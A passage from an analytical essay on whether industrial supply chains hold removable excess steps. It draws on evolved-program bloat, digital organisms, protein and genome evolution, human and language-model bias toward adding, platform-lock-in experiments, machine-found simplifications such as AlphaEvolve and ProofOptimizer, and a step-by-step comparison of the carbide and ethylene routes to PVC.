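which is nine instructions if each input counts as one, as it does in Langdon's programs. Two such selectors can each choose between a pair of inputs, and a third can choose between their results. Joining them saves two instructions, so the whole program needs only 3 × 9 − 2 = 25. The evolved program thus had 15,384 instructions that did nothing, and at least 86 more that did something but that a fresh design could omit. Somebody who patiently deleted all the dead code would stop at 111.

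Useless code can also protect a program. If most of a program does nothing, a random exchange of code will probably hit a useless part, so the offspring will still work. Langdon found that the working core sat near the start of the program's tree-like structure, protected by large blocks of instructions that evolution could change without harm. The core stayed much the same for thousands of generations, although its details differed from run to run.

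This growth seems to have a limit. Once damaging exchanges become rare enough, selection has almost nothing to act on, and program size drifts up and down at random. Langdon's ten longest runs used only 50 programs and had no size limit. Their largest programs reached between 3.6 million and 115 million instructions, but the average program size at the end of each run was at most 6 per cent of that run's peak.

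The result changes when useless instructions use up a limited resource. In the experiments of *The Struggle for Existence* (2023), programs competed for limited computing time. Programs that executed useless instructions wasted some of this time and died out, while useless instructions that a program never reached could persist. Longer programs had an advantage when each program could mutate at only one place, because the mutation was less likely to hit a working instruction in a longer program. This advantage disappeared when the experimenters made the risk to working instructions independent of program length. Programmers can also limit the length directly. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) describes a form of genetic programming whose fixed-length code helps to control bloat because it cannot grow.

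### Twenty-three solutions to one problem

Langdon's runs show how much useless material can accumulate, but they don't compare the working parts of many separate histories. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, made that comparison with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. An organism got extra time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree.

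Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations from the same ancestor, and 23 of them evolved EQU. In each of the 23, they took the first organism that could perform it, replaced its instructions one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, and counted the replacements that destroyed the function. The count ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. Their own hand-written program for EQU had 19 instructions. It seems to be the shortest possible, but they had not proved this. (An exhaustive search had established only that EQU needs at least five NAND operations.)

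The evolved program with a count of 17 had some duplicated parts. Removing either copy left the function intact, so the test counted neither, and the program wasn't really shorter than the hand-written one. All 23 counts are therefore lower limits on the number of instructions the organisms used. The median organism used at least nine more instructions than the hand-written program, and the one with a count of 43 used more than twice as many.

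Not all of that difference is excess. The hand-written program performs only EQU and can't copy itself, while the organisms had to reproduce and usually performed several other functions. In the organism that the researchers studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. A program that is long for one function may be short for several. Selection also put little pressure on the programs to become shorter, since an organism received processing time in proportion to its length, as well as rewards for its functions. And the researchers counted the instructions when EQU first appeared, before later generations could simplify it.

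The case still shows that a design can depend on all its parts without being minimal. Removing any one of those 35 instructions destroyed EQU, yet a different program can perform it with 19. The organisms reached their solutions by modifying code for simpler functions. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. The people who wrote the 19-instruction program knew what they wanted and could skip the intermediate stages. So discovering something may require a long sequence of simpler inventions, even if the finished product doesn't need to retain them.

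### A protein ring and a reduced genome

A real organism can also come to depend on an extra component without gaining anything from it. Cells control their acidity with a molecular pump that contains a ring of proteins. Animals and plants make the ring from two kinds of protein, while fungi need three, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how the third kind became necessary.

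They inferred the ancient proteins from 139 modern sequences, synthesised genes for them and put these into yeast. Two ancient proteins could do the work of the yeast's three. In an ancestor of fungi, a copying error had duplicated the gene for one of the two. Each copy then lost a different part of the surface that attached it to its neighbours. Neither copy could fill all the original protein's positions, so the cell needed both. A single historical mutation in each copy was enough to recreate this dependence.

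A workshop could end up in the same position with two identical machines that can both cut and drill. If the cutter breaks on one and the drill on the other, work can continue without repairs, but the workshop now needs two machines for what one used to do. Structural deepening differs because engineers add a system to get past a limit on performance, whereas Finnigan and colleagues found no apparent new function in the three-protein ring. The ring also became more complex by only one measure, since it needs one more distinct input but has no more positions to fill.

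The evidence that the change was useless is good but not conclusive. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, pointed out that nobody can rule out some subtle advantage, though he thought neutrality the most reasonable default. The change has apparently happened more than once. Von der Dunk and Snel (2020), in *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication*, searched the genomes of 90 species with an automated method and counted 19 separate duplications in this protein family after which the copies diverged in similar ways. They compared sequences and did not test function, and the repetition could be a sign of some hidden benefit. If there was no benefit, the ring is a biological example of separate histories that produced similar results because they share a bias towards adding parts.

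Other additions brought benefits. According to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (2021), the pairing of two units, the first step towards the four-part haemoglobin of vertebrates, may have been neutral, but joining the pairs into fours immediately gave the molecule useful new properties, such as cooperative binding. A biologist could not distinguish this case from the ring by the number of parts alone.

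Clyde Hutchison and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome*, instead removed genes from a living cell. They began with JCVI-syn1.0, a bacterium with 901 genes and a synthetic version of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome. Their first design, based on existing biological knowledge and limited data on which genes the cell could lose, failed to produce a living cell. They then identified many "quasi-essential" genes, without which the cell can survive but grows poorly. They also had to allow for pairs of genes that do the same essential job, because the cell can lose either one but not both. After three rounds of design and testing, they had JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes.

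The other 428 genes were not all excess. The reduced cell takes about three hours to divide, while its predecessor takes about one. It also lives in a rich laboratory medium that supplies nutrients it can't make. A cell in a poorer environment would need more genes, just as a factory that can't buy purified chemicals needs a purification plant. Some of the reduction was therefore possible only because the cell had less to do or could do it more slowly. The remaining 473 genes are not a true minimum either, because the researchers mostly chose which existing genes to keep and did not invent shorter ways of doing the same work. They didn't know what 149 of those genes, about a third of the total, did, which made it hard to design simpler replacements for them.

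### Simple products from long recipes

Iain Johnston and colleagues (2022) argued in *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution* that random mutations produce simple and symmetrical structures much more often than complicated ones, even before natural selection acts. They found this pattern in protein complexes, RNA structures and a model of gene regulation.

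Their argument also relies on counting. Suppose a set of instructions is a string of ten binary digits, and the machine that follows it ignores any digits left over once it has determined the output. If an output takes three digits to specify, the other seven can be anything, so 2⁷ = 128 strings produce it. If an output takes eight digits, only 2² = 4 strings produce it. A random string is 32 times as likely to give the simpler output. Johnston and colleagues express the general relationship as an approximate upper bound on the probability P that random instructions produce an output *x*:

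P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*x*) − *b*)

where K(*x*) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of *x*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the system. Each extra unit of K lowers the bound by the same factor.

Johnston and colleagues measured the complexity of the output, while Langdon and Poli measured the length of the instructions, so their results don't contradict each other. In the ten-digit example, the simple output is the most likely one, and every string that produces it contains seven useless digits. Random search can easily find simple outputs that have long instructions.

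The instructions are the better comparison for industry, because the dispute is about the length of the supply web, not the complexity of its products. A sheet of glass is a simple object, but making it can still require a long web of mines, furnaces and machines. The bias towards simple outputs gives the form-only view some support if people discover production methods partly by chance, since short and repetitive methods should then turn up early. But it gives no reason to think that later modifications will keep those methods short.

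### What carries over to industry

We can infer almost nothing about the size of the excess in industry from its size in these systems. Langdon's program could be more than 99 per cent useless because useless instructions carried no penalty, whereas no steelmaker could run a plant with that much waste. Industry does resemble these systems in how the result depends on the burden of excess and the ease of replacement.

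Market prices act partly like the cost rule in the circuit model. The price of a pump normally includes the cost of making its steel, so a wasteful furnace far upstream makes the pump more expensive. In this respect industry is closer to Suyama and Sato's version, which counts every gate, than to the original. But cheap surplus steps barely affect prices, and replacement in industry costs money and takes time, so industry would probably shed fewer of its surplus parts than the circuits did.

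The experiments also show how an audit of industry could go wrong. A firm might test its process by leaving out one step at a time and checking the product. If two steps did the same job, each would look unnecessary, although the firm could not drop both. Steps that had come to depend on one another would all look essential, although a different process might need only half of them. The digital organisms had both problems. The test can find an isolated useless step, but it can't establish the minimum number of steps for the whole process.

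In *Untamable Curiosity, Innovation, Discovery, and Bricolage*, a commentary on Arthur and Polak's model, Peter Schuster (2006) argued that living things almost never replace an established solution, and that all present cells still use the same basic machinery to make their large molecules. Technology, by contrast, can start again from a new principle, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and this can reset its complexity. If he is right, old parts stay in place less firmly in industry than the protein ring and the genome suggest.

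But Schuster adds in a footnote that a device that is simpler to use generally needs a more complex infrastructure to produce it. A candle needs a fairly simple workshop and a match, while an electric bulb needs a bulb factory, house wiring and a power station.

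## Experiments in simplifying designs, by people and by machines

An engineer can ask what each stage of a plant is for and remove the useless ones, whereas a bacterium can't inspect its own genes this way. But this ability helps little if people rarely think of removing things. Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, found in eight experiments that people usually look for something to add, and so miss good solutions that take something away.

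### People who add by default

In one experiment, a Lego roof rested on a single block at one corner, above a figurine. Participants had to make the roof strong enough to hold a masonry brick without crushing the figurine. They could add more supports for 10 cents each, or remove the block for free so that the roof sat flat on the wide pillar underneath. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 40 of 98 participants removed the block. The experimenters told another 99 people that added pieces cost 10 cents "but removing pieces is free", and 60 of them removed the block.

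Adams says in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* that the extra words were unnecessary, because when the researchers quizzed people in both groups, they already knew that removing pieces was free. So at least some of the people who added pieces had never considered the cheaper solution. In other experiments, participants overlooked removal more often when they had only one attempt at a problem or had to keep something else in mind.

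Adams and colleagues also looked at suggestions sent to a new university president, and only 11 per cent involved removing anything. In the commentary *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), Tom Meyvis and Heeyoung Yoon suggest that such figures may also be low because people expect less credit for removing something and assume that existing features are there for a reason. In a chemical plant that assumption is often correct, so an engineer who leaves an unexplained filter alone is not necessarily biased.

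Later studies give mixed evidence on how general the habit is. Participants in a 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something, according to FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, tested 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children. The adults as a group showed no preference for adding on neutral grid patterns. In the Lego task, a preference appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Swedish adults removed things more often than Americans in some tasks, and the children added more than the adults in the grid task. In a computer game, people who had just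 learned to open doors by removing blocks tended to keep removing them. The samples were small, but the results suggest that the habit depends partly on practice, so an engineer who has spent years cutting costs may not have it.

A simple model gives some idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a plant acquires *a* surplus steps a year, and its engineers notice and remove a fraction *q* of the existing ones each year. The surplus stops growing when removals equal additions, which happens at

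E = *a*/*q*

With ten new surplus steps a year and one in five removed, E settles at 50. In the Lego experiment, the reminder raised the share of people who found the removal from 41 to 61 per cent. If *q* changed in the same proportion, engineers who never got such a reminder would end up with about one and a half times as many surplus steps as those who did. So a neglect of this strength would make an existing excess noticeably worse, but it would not by itself turn a lean industry into a bloated one. (A toy with one badly placed block tells us nothing about *a* or *q* in a steelworks.)

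Chances to simplify are probably neglected more between firms than inside a single plant, because it is nobody's job to ask whether a supplier's last purification step and a customer's first one are both necessary.

### Language models that add more

An AI that learned to design from human examples could have picked up the human habit of adding rather than removing. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, asked several language models to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Both "abba" and "bb" are correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a letter every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5 per cent of its valid answers. Asked to make two Lego towers of five and four bricks the same height, Claude 3.5 Sonnet again always added a brick, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98 per cent of its valid answers. The preference for adding is common but not universal, even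 among models of the same generation.

Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, asked both people and OpenAI's models to make a small grid symmetrical and to edit a summary. Across the two tasks, people chose to add in 57 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 71 per cent. In a second study with new participants, people did so in 54 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 96 per cent.

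People also responded to the cost of adding. In the second study's grid task, the share who added fell from 69 to 40 per cent when removal took fewer moves. GPT-4o added about 96 per cent of the time in either case. The wording mattered too. When Uhler and colleagues asked GPT-4 to "improve" a summary rather than "edit" it, the share of longer versions rose from 76 to 96 per cent. (A longer summary may of course be a better one.)

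GPT-4 got fewer than 4 per cent of the grids right in every condition, so its answers are poor evidence of how a competent designer would behave. GPT-4o's results are better evidence. Of its correct solutions, 95 per cent were additive, against 47 per cent of people's. Both models are several generations old, and more capable ones may behave differently.

The habit may come from models' training text, since English words for increase, such as "add" and "more", are more common than words for decrease. FORRT's *More is Better* reports that a German replication confirmed the difference in word frequencies but found no consistent bias in the patterns of word meaning it measured.

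Nobody in these experiments scored the model on how few parts its answer had. This limits what the experiments imply about a superintelligent designer, which need not follow its first inclination when it works towards a stated objective. The language model discussed below, which researchers trained to shorten mathematical proofs, shows how far a suitable reward can change the behaviour.

### Laboratory markets with an inferior platform

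Someone who sees a better design may still be unable to adopt it alone, as in the earlier case of 100 firms that shared a needless drying step. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether people in a laboratory get stuck in this way. Four players, two each of two types (like buyers and sellers), chose between platforms A and B. Each player gained when more players of the opposite type chose the same platform, and lost when the other player of their own type did.

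Under one set of payoffs, each player earned 9 points a period if all four used platform A, and 7 if all four used platform B. A player who moved from B to A alone earned only 1. Both outcomes were therefore Nash equilibria. Platform B could have a monopoly for the first five periods, after which the players chose freely for ten periods.

In 60 contests of this kind, the players never got stuck on the inferior platform. "Somehow, the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem", the experimenters wrote, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). In *Competing Matchmakers* (2011), Hossain, Minor and Morgan again found that markets went to the more efficient platform, even where theory allowed two platforms to coexist.

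The payoffs help explain why escape was easy. A player who moves to A first loses 6 points in that period. If the others follow in the next period, the player then gains 2 points a period and recovers the loss in three periods. A firm that has just built a plant for an old standard can't try the new one for a single period in the hope that others will follow. In terms of the condition for a surplus step to survive, the cost of conversion (F) was zero in the laboratory, and the loss from moving alone (L) was small and brief.

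The result is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students. With the original payoffs and an inferior platform that started first, the better platform's share stayed above 80 per cent once the players had some experience. The researchers then raised one payoff from 13 points before fees to 24. A player received this payoff for using inferior platform B together with both players of the opposite type while the other player of the same type was elsewhere. This situation isn't part of any of the game's stable outcomes, except those that involve random choice, so under standard theory the change shouldn't matter. But the better platform's share fell below 30 per cent in the last ten periods.

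Heggedal and Helland think the players were learning from rewards rather than reasoning about equilibria, so that an occasional large payoff on B drew them back to it. In industry, a supplier that stays with an old standard after its competitors leave may similarly earn very good profits for a while from the customers who remain. Heggedal and Helland also found that a head start for the inferior platform made players significantly less likely to coordinate on the better one later.

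Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs in Hossain and Morgan's study left out learning by use and the growth of complementary products. He thought it would be easy to choose payoffs like Arthur's that quickly led to lock-in. His point is fair, because the leading technology in Arthur's model keeps improving as people adopt it, while the platforms in the laboratory stayed the same.

The experiments therefore show that small groups can often abandon an inferior standard when switching costs little and everyone can see the payoffs. This gives the form-only view some support for standards that are easy to change, but much less for a material specification that shapes 100 plants. The players were also given both platforms, so they never had to discover that a better one existed, which is the main difficulty in shortening an industrial process.

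### Machine search where people had already searched

Computers can search for shorter versions of procedures people already use. This is the closest thing available to a superintelligent redesign, and in mathematics a checker can confirm that the shorter version does the same job. Because the task and the known principles stay fixed, any reduction is in excess complexity.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of computer programs. A language model alters some of the better programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results on whatever the user wants to improve, and the process repeats. This is close to genetic programming, except that a language model writes the variations.

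One of its tasks was to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The product has 16 entries, and the standard method uses four multiplications for each, or 64 in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, as Google DeepMind (2022) describes. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

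AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years, according to *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It found the method indirectly, by developing a minimal program supplied by Google DeepMind (2025) into an optimisation procedure that could search for multiplication schemes. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) then gave a version that needs only rational coefficients. A method with 47 multiplications already existed, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses finding a method with 47 or fewer for complex numbers as a problem for AI systems.

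Strassen's idea therefore removed 23 per cent of the multiplications, and the machine's later discovery removed another 2 per cent. AlphaDev, an earlier Google DeepMind system, made a similarly small reduction in 2023, shortening a routine for sorting three numbers by about 6 per cent, from 18 machine instructions to 17. Programmers had already worked hard on such routines because computers run them constantly.

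A small saving doesn't prove that the old procedure was close to the minimum. Nobody knows the smallest possible number of multiplications for 4×4 complex matrices, so 2 per cent is only a lower limit on the excess in Strassen's method. Someone who looked for improvements on the standard method in 1968 and found none would have measured its excess as zero.

The percentage saved also depends on the size of the task. To multiply 1,024×1,024 matrices, a programmer can apply a 4×4 method at five successive levels, and the saving compounds each time. This cuts the total by about 10 per cent, to (48/49)⁵ of what it was. An improvement to an industrial step that appears at many points in the supply web could add up similarly.

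### Machine search where nobody had tried to be brief

AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers usually train these systems by rewarding correct proofs, with no extra reward for short ones, and the proofs can be very long. Seed-Prover, for example, solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a Lean proof that runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the corresponding informal proof. Some of that length is unavoidable, because a formal proof has to spell out details that a human reader would accept without explanation.

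Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a fairly small language model to shorten such proofs. The reward was the fraction by which a proof got shorter, or zero if Lean rejected the shorter version. The system writes many candidates for each proof, keeps the shortest that Lean accepts, and starts again from that. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the average length fell from 334 tokens (roughly, words and symbols) to 75. On PutnamBench, a set of harder, university-level problems, it fell from 1,468 to 811.

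Gu and colleagues report that proofs shrank by an average of 88 per cent for miniF2F and 57 per cent for PutnamBench, counting short and long proofs equally. Total length fell less, by 78 and 45 per cent, because the longest proofs shrank by the smallest proportion. Total length is the more useful measure for industry, where the question is how much shorter the whole web would be. The long proofs may have contained less excess, or their excess may have been harder to find.

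Very little of the saving came from deleting steps that did nothing. Before the language model began, a simple program removed every step that had no effect on the state of the proof, which shortened the miniF2F proofs by about 10 per cent and the PutnamBench proofs by about 7 per cent. The rest came from rewriting. An industrial audit that looked only for steps that do nothing could also miss most of the excess. The case of the digital organisms with 35 necessary instructions already suggested this.

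Repairing failed proofs helped, but less than making more attempts. When a shortened proof failed, the researchers sometimes asked a proof-writing AI to repair it using the error messages. The repaired proofs were often longer than the originals. Of 2,840 successful repairs on miniF2F, only 137 were shorter than the best version already found, even after idle steps were removed. The AI that made the repairs had been trained to produce correct proofs, with no reward for brevity. Engineers who have to get a failing plant running again quickly are in a similar position, and on the accumulation view, this is how workarounds build up.

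The experiment also qualifies the findings that language models tend to add. With one attempt at each miniF2F proof, the model cut the length by 18 per cent on average before it was trained to simplify proofs and by 64 per cent afterwards. On this task, a reward for brevity was enough to overcome any habit of adding that the model had acquired from human text.

| Procedure and measure | Had anyone tried hard to shorten it? | Before | After | Saving |
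|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 matrices, standard method to Strassen's (multiplications) | Apparently not | 64 | 49 | 23% |
| 4×4 matrices, Strassen's method to AlphaEvolve's (multiplications) | Yes, for decades | 49 | 48 | 2% |
| Sorting three numbers, AlphaDev (instructions) | Yes | 18 | 17 | 6% |
| PutnamBench proofs, ProofOptimizer (average tokens) | No | 1,468 | 811 | 45% |
| miniF2F proofs, ProofOptimizer (average tokens) | No | 334 | 75 | 78% |

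The savings are small where people had tried to make a procedure short and large where nobody had. Programs evolved with no penalty on length also fit this pattern, since they were more than 99 per cent useless. The cases differ in many other ways, so the best comparison is between the two matrix results, which concern the same task and use the same measure.

There are two reasons to be careful with the proofs. First, machines wrote the originals, and people might have written shorter ones, although Gu and colleagues note that earlier methods could also shorten human proofs. Second, a Lean proof can use a large library of existing theorems and commands that carry out many small steps automatically. The token count omits these, just as a count of the parts in an electric bulb omits the power station, so a proof of 75 tokens may depend on as much hidden work as one of 334.

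Chemistry could extend the comparison to physical processes. Chemists compete to find short routes to famous molecules such as Taxol but have less reason to shorten the routes to obscure ones. If the pattern holds, a computer that plans syntheses should save few steps on famous molecules and many on obscure ones.

### Which of these industry resembles

Firms minimise cost, which puts industry somewhere between the two groups. Furnaces and distillation columns are so expensive that engineers have tried for generations to do without them, much as mathematicians tried to do without the forty-ninth multiplication. Nobody tries that hard to eliminate a cheap rinse or a second inspection. These steps are more like the tokens in a machine-written proof, except that each step still costs money.

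Suppose a process has 100 steps, of which 20 account for 90 per cent of the cost (these shares are invented), and a redesign could remove 2 per cent of the expensive steps, as in the matrix case, and 45 per cent of the cheap ones, as with the PutnamBench proofs. It would remove about 36 steps but only about 6 per cent of the cost. The 45 per cent is probably too high for industry, because even cheap steps face some pressure that proof steps don't. But the example shows how the form-only view could be nearly right about cost and wrong about the number of steps.

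A superintelligent designer might be no more interested in removing cheap steps than a firm is. It would be interested if it had to build and maintain a separate machine for each step, as a small self-sufficient AI population would.

Finding the shorter process would also be much harder than shortening a proof. ProofOptimizer generated 64 candidates in each of six rounds and 1,024 in each of two more, a total of 2,432 per proof, and the last two rounds still brought significant improvements. In a separate batch of attempts on PutnamBench, Lean rejected almost three-quarters of the candidates, but each rejection takes only a little computing time. Testing 2,432 industrial processes in one pilot plant, at a week each, would take about 47 years, and many of the failures would ruin equipment or materials. An AI could run many pilot plants at once and rule out most candidates by simulation, but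 the simulations would have to be accurate about corrosion, impurities and the other slow or rare problems that extra steps are often there to prevent.

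## Industries that reached the same product by different histories

If history determines only the form of industry, countries with different pasts should make the same product by different methods in about the same number of steps. Polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic used in drainpipes and window frames, offers a fairly direct test because two methods of making it are used on a huge scale. Most of the world makes it from oil or natural gas via ethylene, while much of China's industry makes it from coal and limestone via acetylene. Both routes produce vinyl chloride, a small molecule that manufacturers link into long chains in the last stage.

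### Two routes to PVC

On the Chinese route, producers burn limestone to make lime and bake coal to make coke. They then heat the two together in an electric arc furnace at 2,000 to 2,100°C:

CaO + 3C → CaC₂ + CO

The solid product is calcium carbide. According to EPA's *Calcium Carbide Manufacturing* (1995), a description by the US Environmental Protection Agency, a tonne of it takes about 991 kg of lime, 683 kg of coke and up to 20 kg of the paste that forms the furnace's electrodes. Operators crush the carbide in an inert gas or a strong draught, because damp air releases explosive acetylene from it. At the next stage they add water on purpose:

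CaC₂ + 2H₂O → C₂H₂ + Ca(OH)₂

The acetylene (C₂H₂) then passes with hydrogen chloride over carbon pellets soaked in mercury chloride, and the two gases combine directly into vinyl chloride (C₂H₃Cl). FOSSEE, an Indian project for open-source engineering software, reports a yield of 97 per cent for this reaction.

Making vinyl chloride takes three reactions from ethylene (C₂H₄) but only one from acetylene. Manufacturers first add chlorine to ethylene to make ethylene dichloride, C₂H₄Cl₂. A furnace at about 500°C then splits this into vinyl chloride and hydrogen chloride, according to *Vinyl chloride production*, an Indian course text from NPTEL. Half of the chlorine is now in the hydrogen chloride, so a third reaction combines that with oxygen and more ethylene to make more ethylene dichloride. Westlake Vinnolit, which licenses the process, says that reusing hydrogen chloride this way and recovering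 it from wastes let a plant use all its chlorine.

In this comparison, a step is an operation that extracts a material from the earth, changes it chemically, mixes it into a new material, purifies it, dries it or crushes it. Pumping, heating, cooling, compression, storage and transport do not count. Several washes in a row count as one step, and so do several distillation columns in a row.

| Stage | Carbide route | Steps | Ethylene route, from natural gas | Steps |
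|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbon | Mine coal, wash it, bake it into coke, dry the coke; quarry limestone, crush it, burn it to lime; smelt carbide, crush it, add water; scrub the acetylene, dry it | 12 | Extract gas, remove acid gases, dry it, separate the ethane; crack the ethane with steam; remove acid gases, dry the mixture, convert stray acetylene, distil the ethylene | 9 |
| Chlorine | Extract salt, purify the brine, electrolyse it, dry the chlorine, burn it with hydrogen to make hydrogen chloride | 5 | Extract salt, purify the brine, electrolyse it, dry the chlorine | 4 |
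| Vinyl chloride | Combine acetylene with hydrogen chloride, wash the product, distil it | 3 | Add chlorine to ethylene; combine more ethylene with hydrogen chloride and oxygen; wash the ethylene dichloride, distil it, split it, distil the products | 6 |
| Polymer | Polymerise, strip out leftover vinyl chloride, dry the powder | 3 | The same | 3 |
| Total | | 23 | | 22 |

The totals are nearly equal, as the form-only view would predict. A plant that starts from crude oil needs desalting and distillation instead of the gas treatment, and its total is similar. Another careful count could easily differ by a few steps. George Mason University's *Industry Structure and Technology for PVC Production* (2022) notes that American producers all use the same basic technologies but implement them differently, even between sites owned by the same company.

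The two totals break down differently. The carbide route takes more steps than the ethylene route to make its hydrocarbon, acetylene, but only half as many to turn it into vinyl chloride, because acetylene is reactive enough to take up hydrogen chloride directly. One step on the ethylene route only removes stray acetylene.

The two routes are also equal or nearly equal at other levels of detail. In a Chinese life-cycle study, Tao divides the carbide route into four units: carbide, acetylene, vinyl chloride and PVC. The ethylene route also has four at that level: ethylene, ethylene dichloride, vinyl chloride and PVC. The carbide route has eight chemical reactions and the ethylene route has seven. But the longest chain of steps is 15 for carbide and 17 for ethylene, because coal, limestone and salt can go through their early stages in parallel.

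### Moving the boundary

The count so far covers only the main materials. In its latest environmental profile of PVC, the European vinyl manufacturers' association traces the plastic's raw materials back through every upstream process to extraction (ECVM, 2026). Extending the step count upstream in the same way gives rougher but still informative figures.

| Added to the count | Carbide route | Ethylene route |
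|---|---|---|
| Main materials | 23 | 22 |
| Catalysts and electrodes | +11 | +22 |
| Utilities | +5 | +4 |
| Waste treatment | +8 | +4 |
| Total | 47 | 52 |

Making the carbide route's catalyst takes seven steps: mining mercury ore, crushing it, roasting it, converting the mercury to its chloride, activating carbon, soaking the carbon in the chloride and drying it. The furnace electrodes take four more: mining anthracite, crushing it, distilling pitch from coal tar and mixing the paste. The ethylene route typically uses three catalysts, based on iron, copper and palladium, and the last two use alumina as a support. These materials require four kinds of ore, each with its own mine and crusher. The count leaves out the steps needed to make further inputs, such as coke for the iron furnace and acid for the copper plant, which would add many more.

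Utilities hardly change the comparison of step counts, although the carbide route uses a great deal of electricity. Both routes need steam, power, clean water and gases separated from air, and the carbide route also needs coal crushed for its power station. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Life cycle assessment and sustainable production evaluation of calcium carbide industry*, found that carbide's environmental performance was most sensitive to coal-fired electricity. A step count doesn't capture this effect, because generating electricity counts as one step regardless of the amount.

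Waste treatment adds more steps to the carbide route than to the ethylene route. By the chemical equation, every tonne of vinyl chloride leaves about 1.2 tonnes of slaked lime. The plant has to press the water out of this slag and dry it before a cement works can burn it. *Application technology of calcium carbide slag* describes a cement works in Shaanxi that does this. Three steps deal only with mercury. They catch it from the product gas, treat contaminated acid and recover it from old catalyst. The other three filter dust, burn carbon monoxide and scrub sulphur from the boiler smoke. An ethylene plant strips and purifies its waste water, burns its chlorinated residues and recovers hydrogen chloride from the fumes.

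Which route is longer therefore depends on the boundary. When the boundary includes main materials and waste treatment, the carbide route has 31 steps and the ethylene route has 26. When it also includes catalysts, the ethylene route is longer. Neither route has twice as many steps as the other under any boundary used here, but a reasonable change in the rules can create or remove a gap of five or ten steps.

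The mercury steps are a plausible example of excess. Vinyl chloride production is the largest remaining intentional industrial use of mercury, and mines supply a significant part of that mercury, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG COP6 Statement on VCM* (2025). The chemicals company Johnson Matthey's *Profitable and mercury-free vinyl chloride monomer production that protects the environment* advertises a gold-based catalyst for the same reaction. Gold would remove the three mercury-treatment steps but add perhaps two others, because its path from ore to metal is longer. It is disputed whether gold performs as well. Under the Minamata Convention, the international treaty on mercury, a ban on mercury in this process takes effect five years after the member states agree that mercury-free catalysts are technically and economically feasible. They could not reach consensus on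 this in November 2025, according to the Convention's *Decision MC-6/5* (2025), and will return to it at their next meeting.

### Why China uses coal

China made 22.32 million tonnes of PVC in the first 11 months of 2025, according to SunSirs' *PVC Awaits Supply-Demand Improvement Next Year*, a report by a Chinese commodity-data firm. Total output grew by 4.35 per cent, carbide-based output by 1.95 per cent and ethylene-based output by 11.48 per cent. The carbide share follows from these figures. If it was *c* a year earlier, then

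1.95*c* + 11.48(1 − *c*) = 4.35

which gives *c* ≈ 0.75, and a year of slower growth brings it down to about 0.73. This agrees with the 28 per cent of Chinese capacity that SunSirs' *PVC's Downside Potential Remains Limited* attributes to ethylene. Johnson Matthey puts the acetylene route's share of world vinyl chloride production at about a third, and nearly all of this is Chinese. S&amp;P Global's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer* (2025) says mainland China is now the only region with major acetylene-based plants, and points to its large coal resources.

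Price explains much of the choice. In May 2026, even after ethylene had become cheaper and carbide more expensive, PVC from ethylene still cost 1,812 yuan a tonne more to make in China than PVC from carbide (Mysteel's *China May PVC ethylene-calcium carbide cost gap shrinks 26.13%* (2026)). Policy also matters, since the threat of a mercury ban makes a new carbide plant a riskier investment. History matters less. A carbide producer that already owns furnaces, and perhaps a cement works that uses the slag, will keep running them at prices that would not justify building them. But most of the capacity added in 2025 uses ethylene, so the industry's past use of carbide has not determined the choice for new plants.

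Producers that start from coal can use ethylene instead of acetylene. They can turn the coal into methanol and the methanol into ethylene, as several Chinese plants do commercially. Having coal makes some methods more likely than others, but which of them a producer uses depends on prices, policy and existing plants.

The two products also differ slightly. Argus, a price-reporting agency, describes carbide PVC as lower in quality, with limited applications. If some steps in the ethylene route are needed to reach a higher quality, the two counts aren't for quite the same task.

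### Three ways to fix nitrogen

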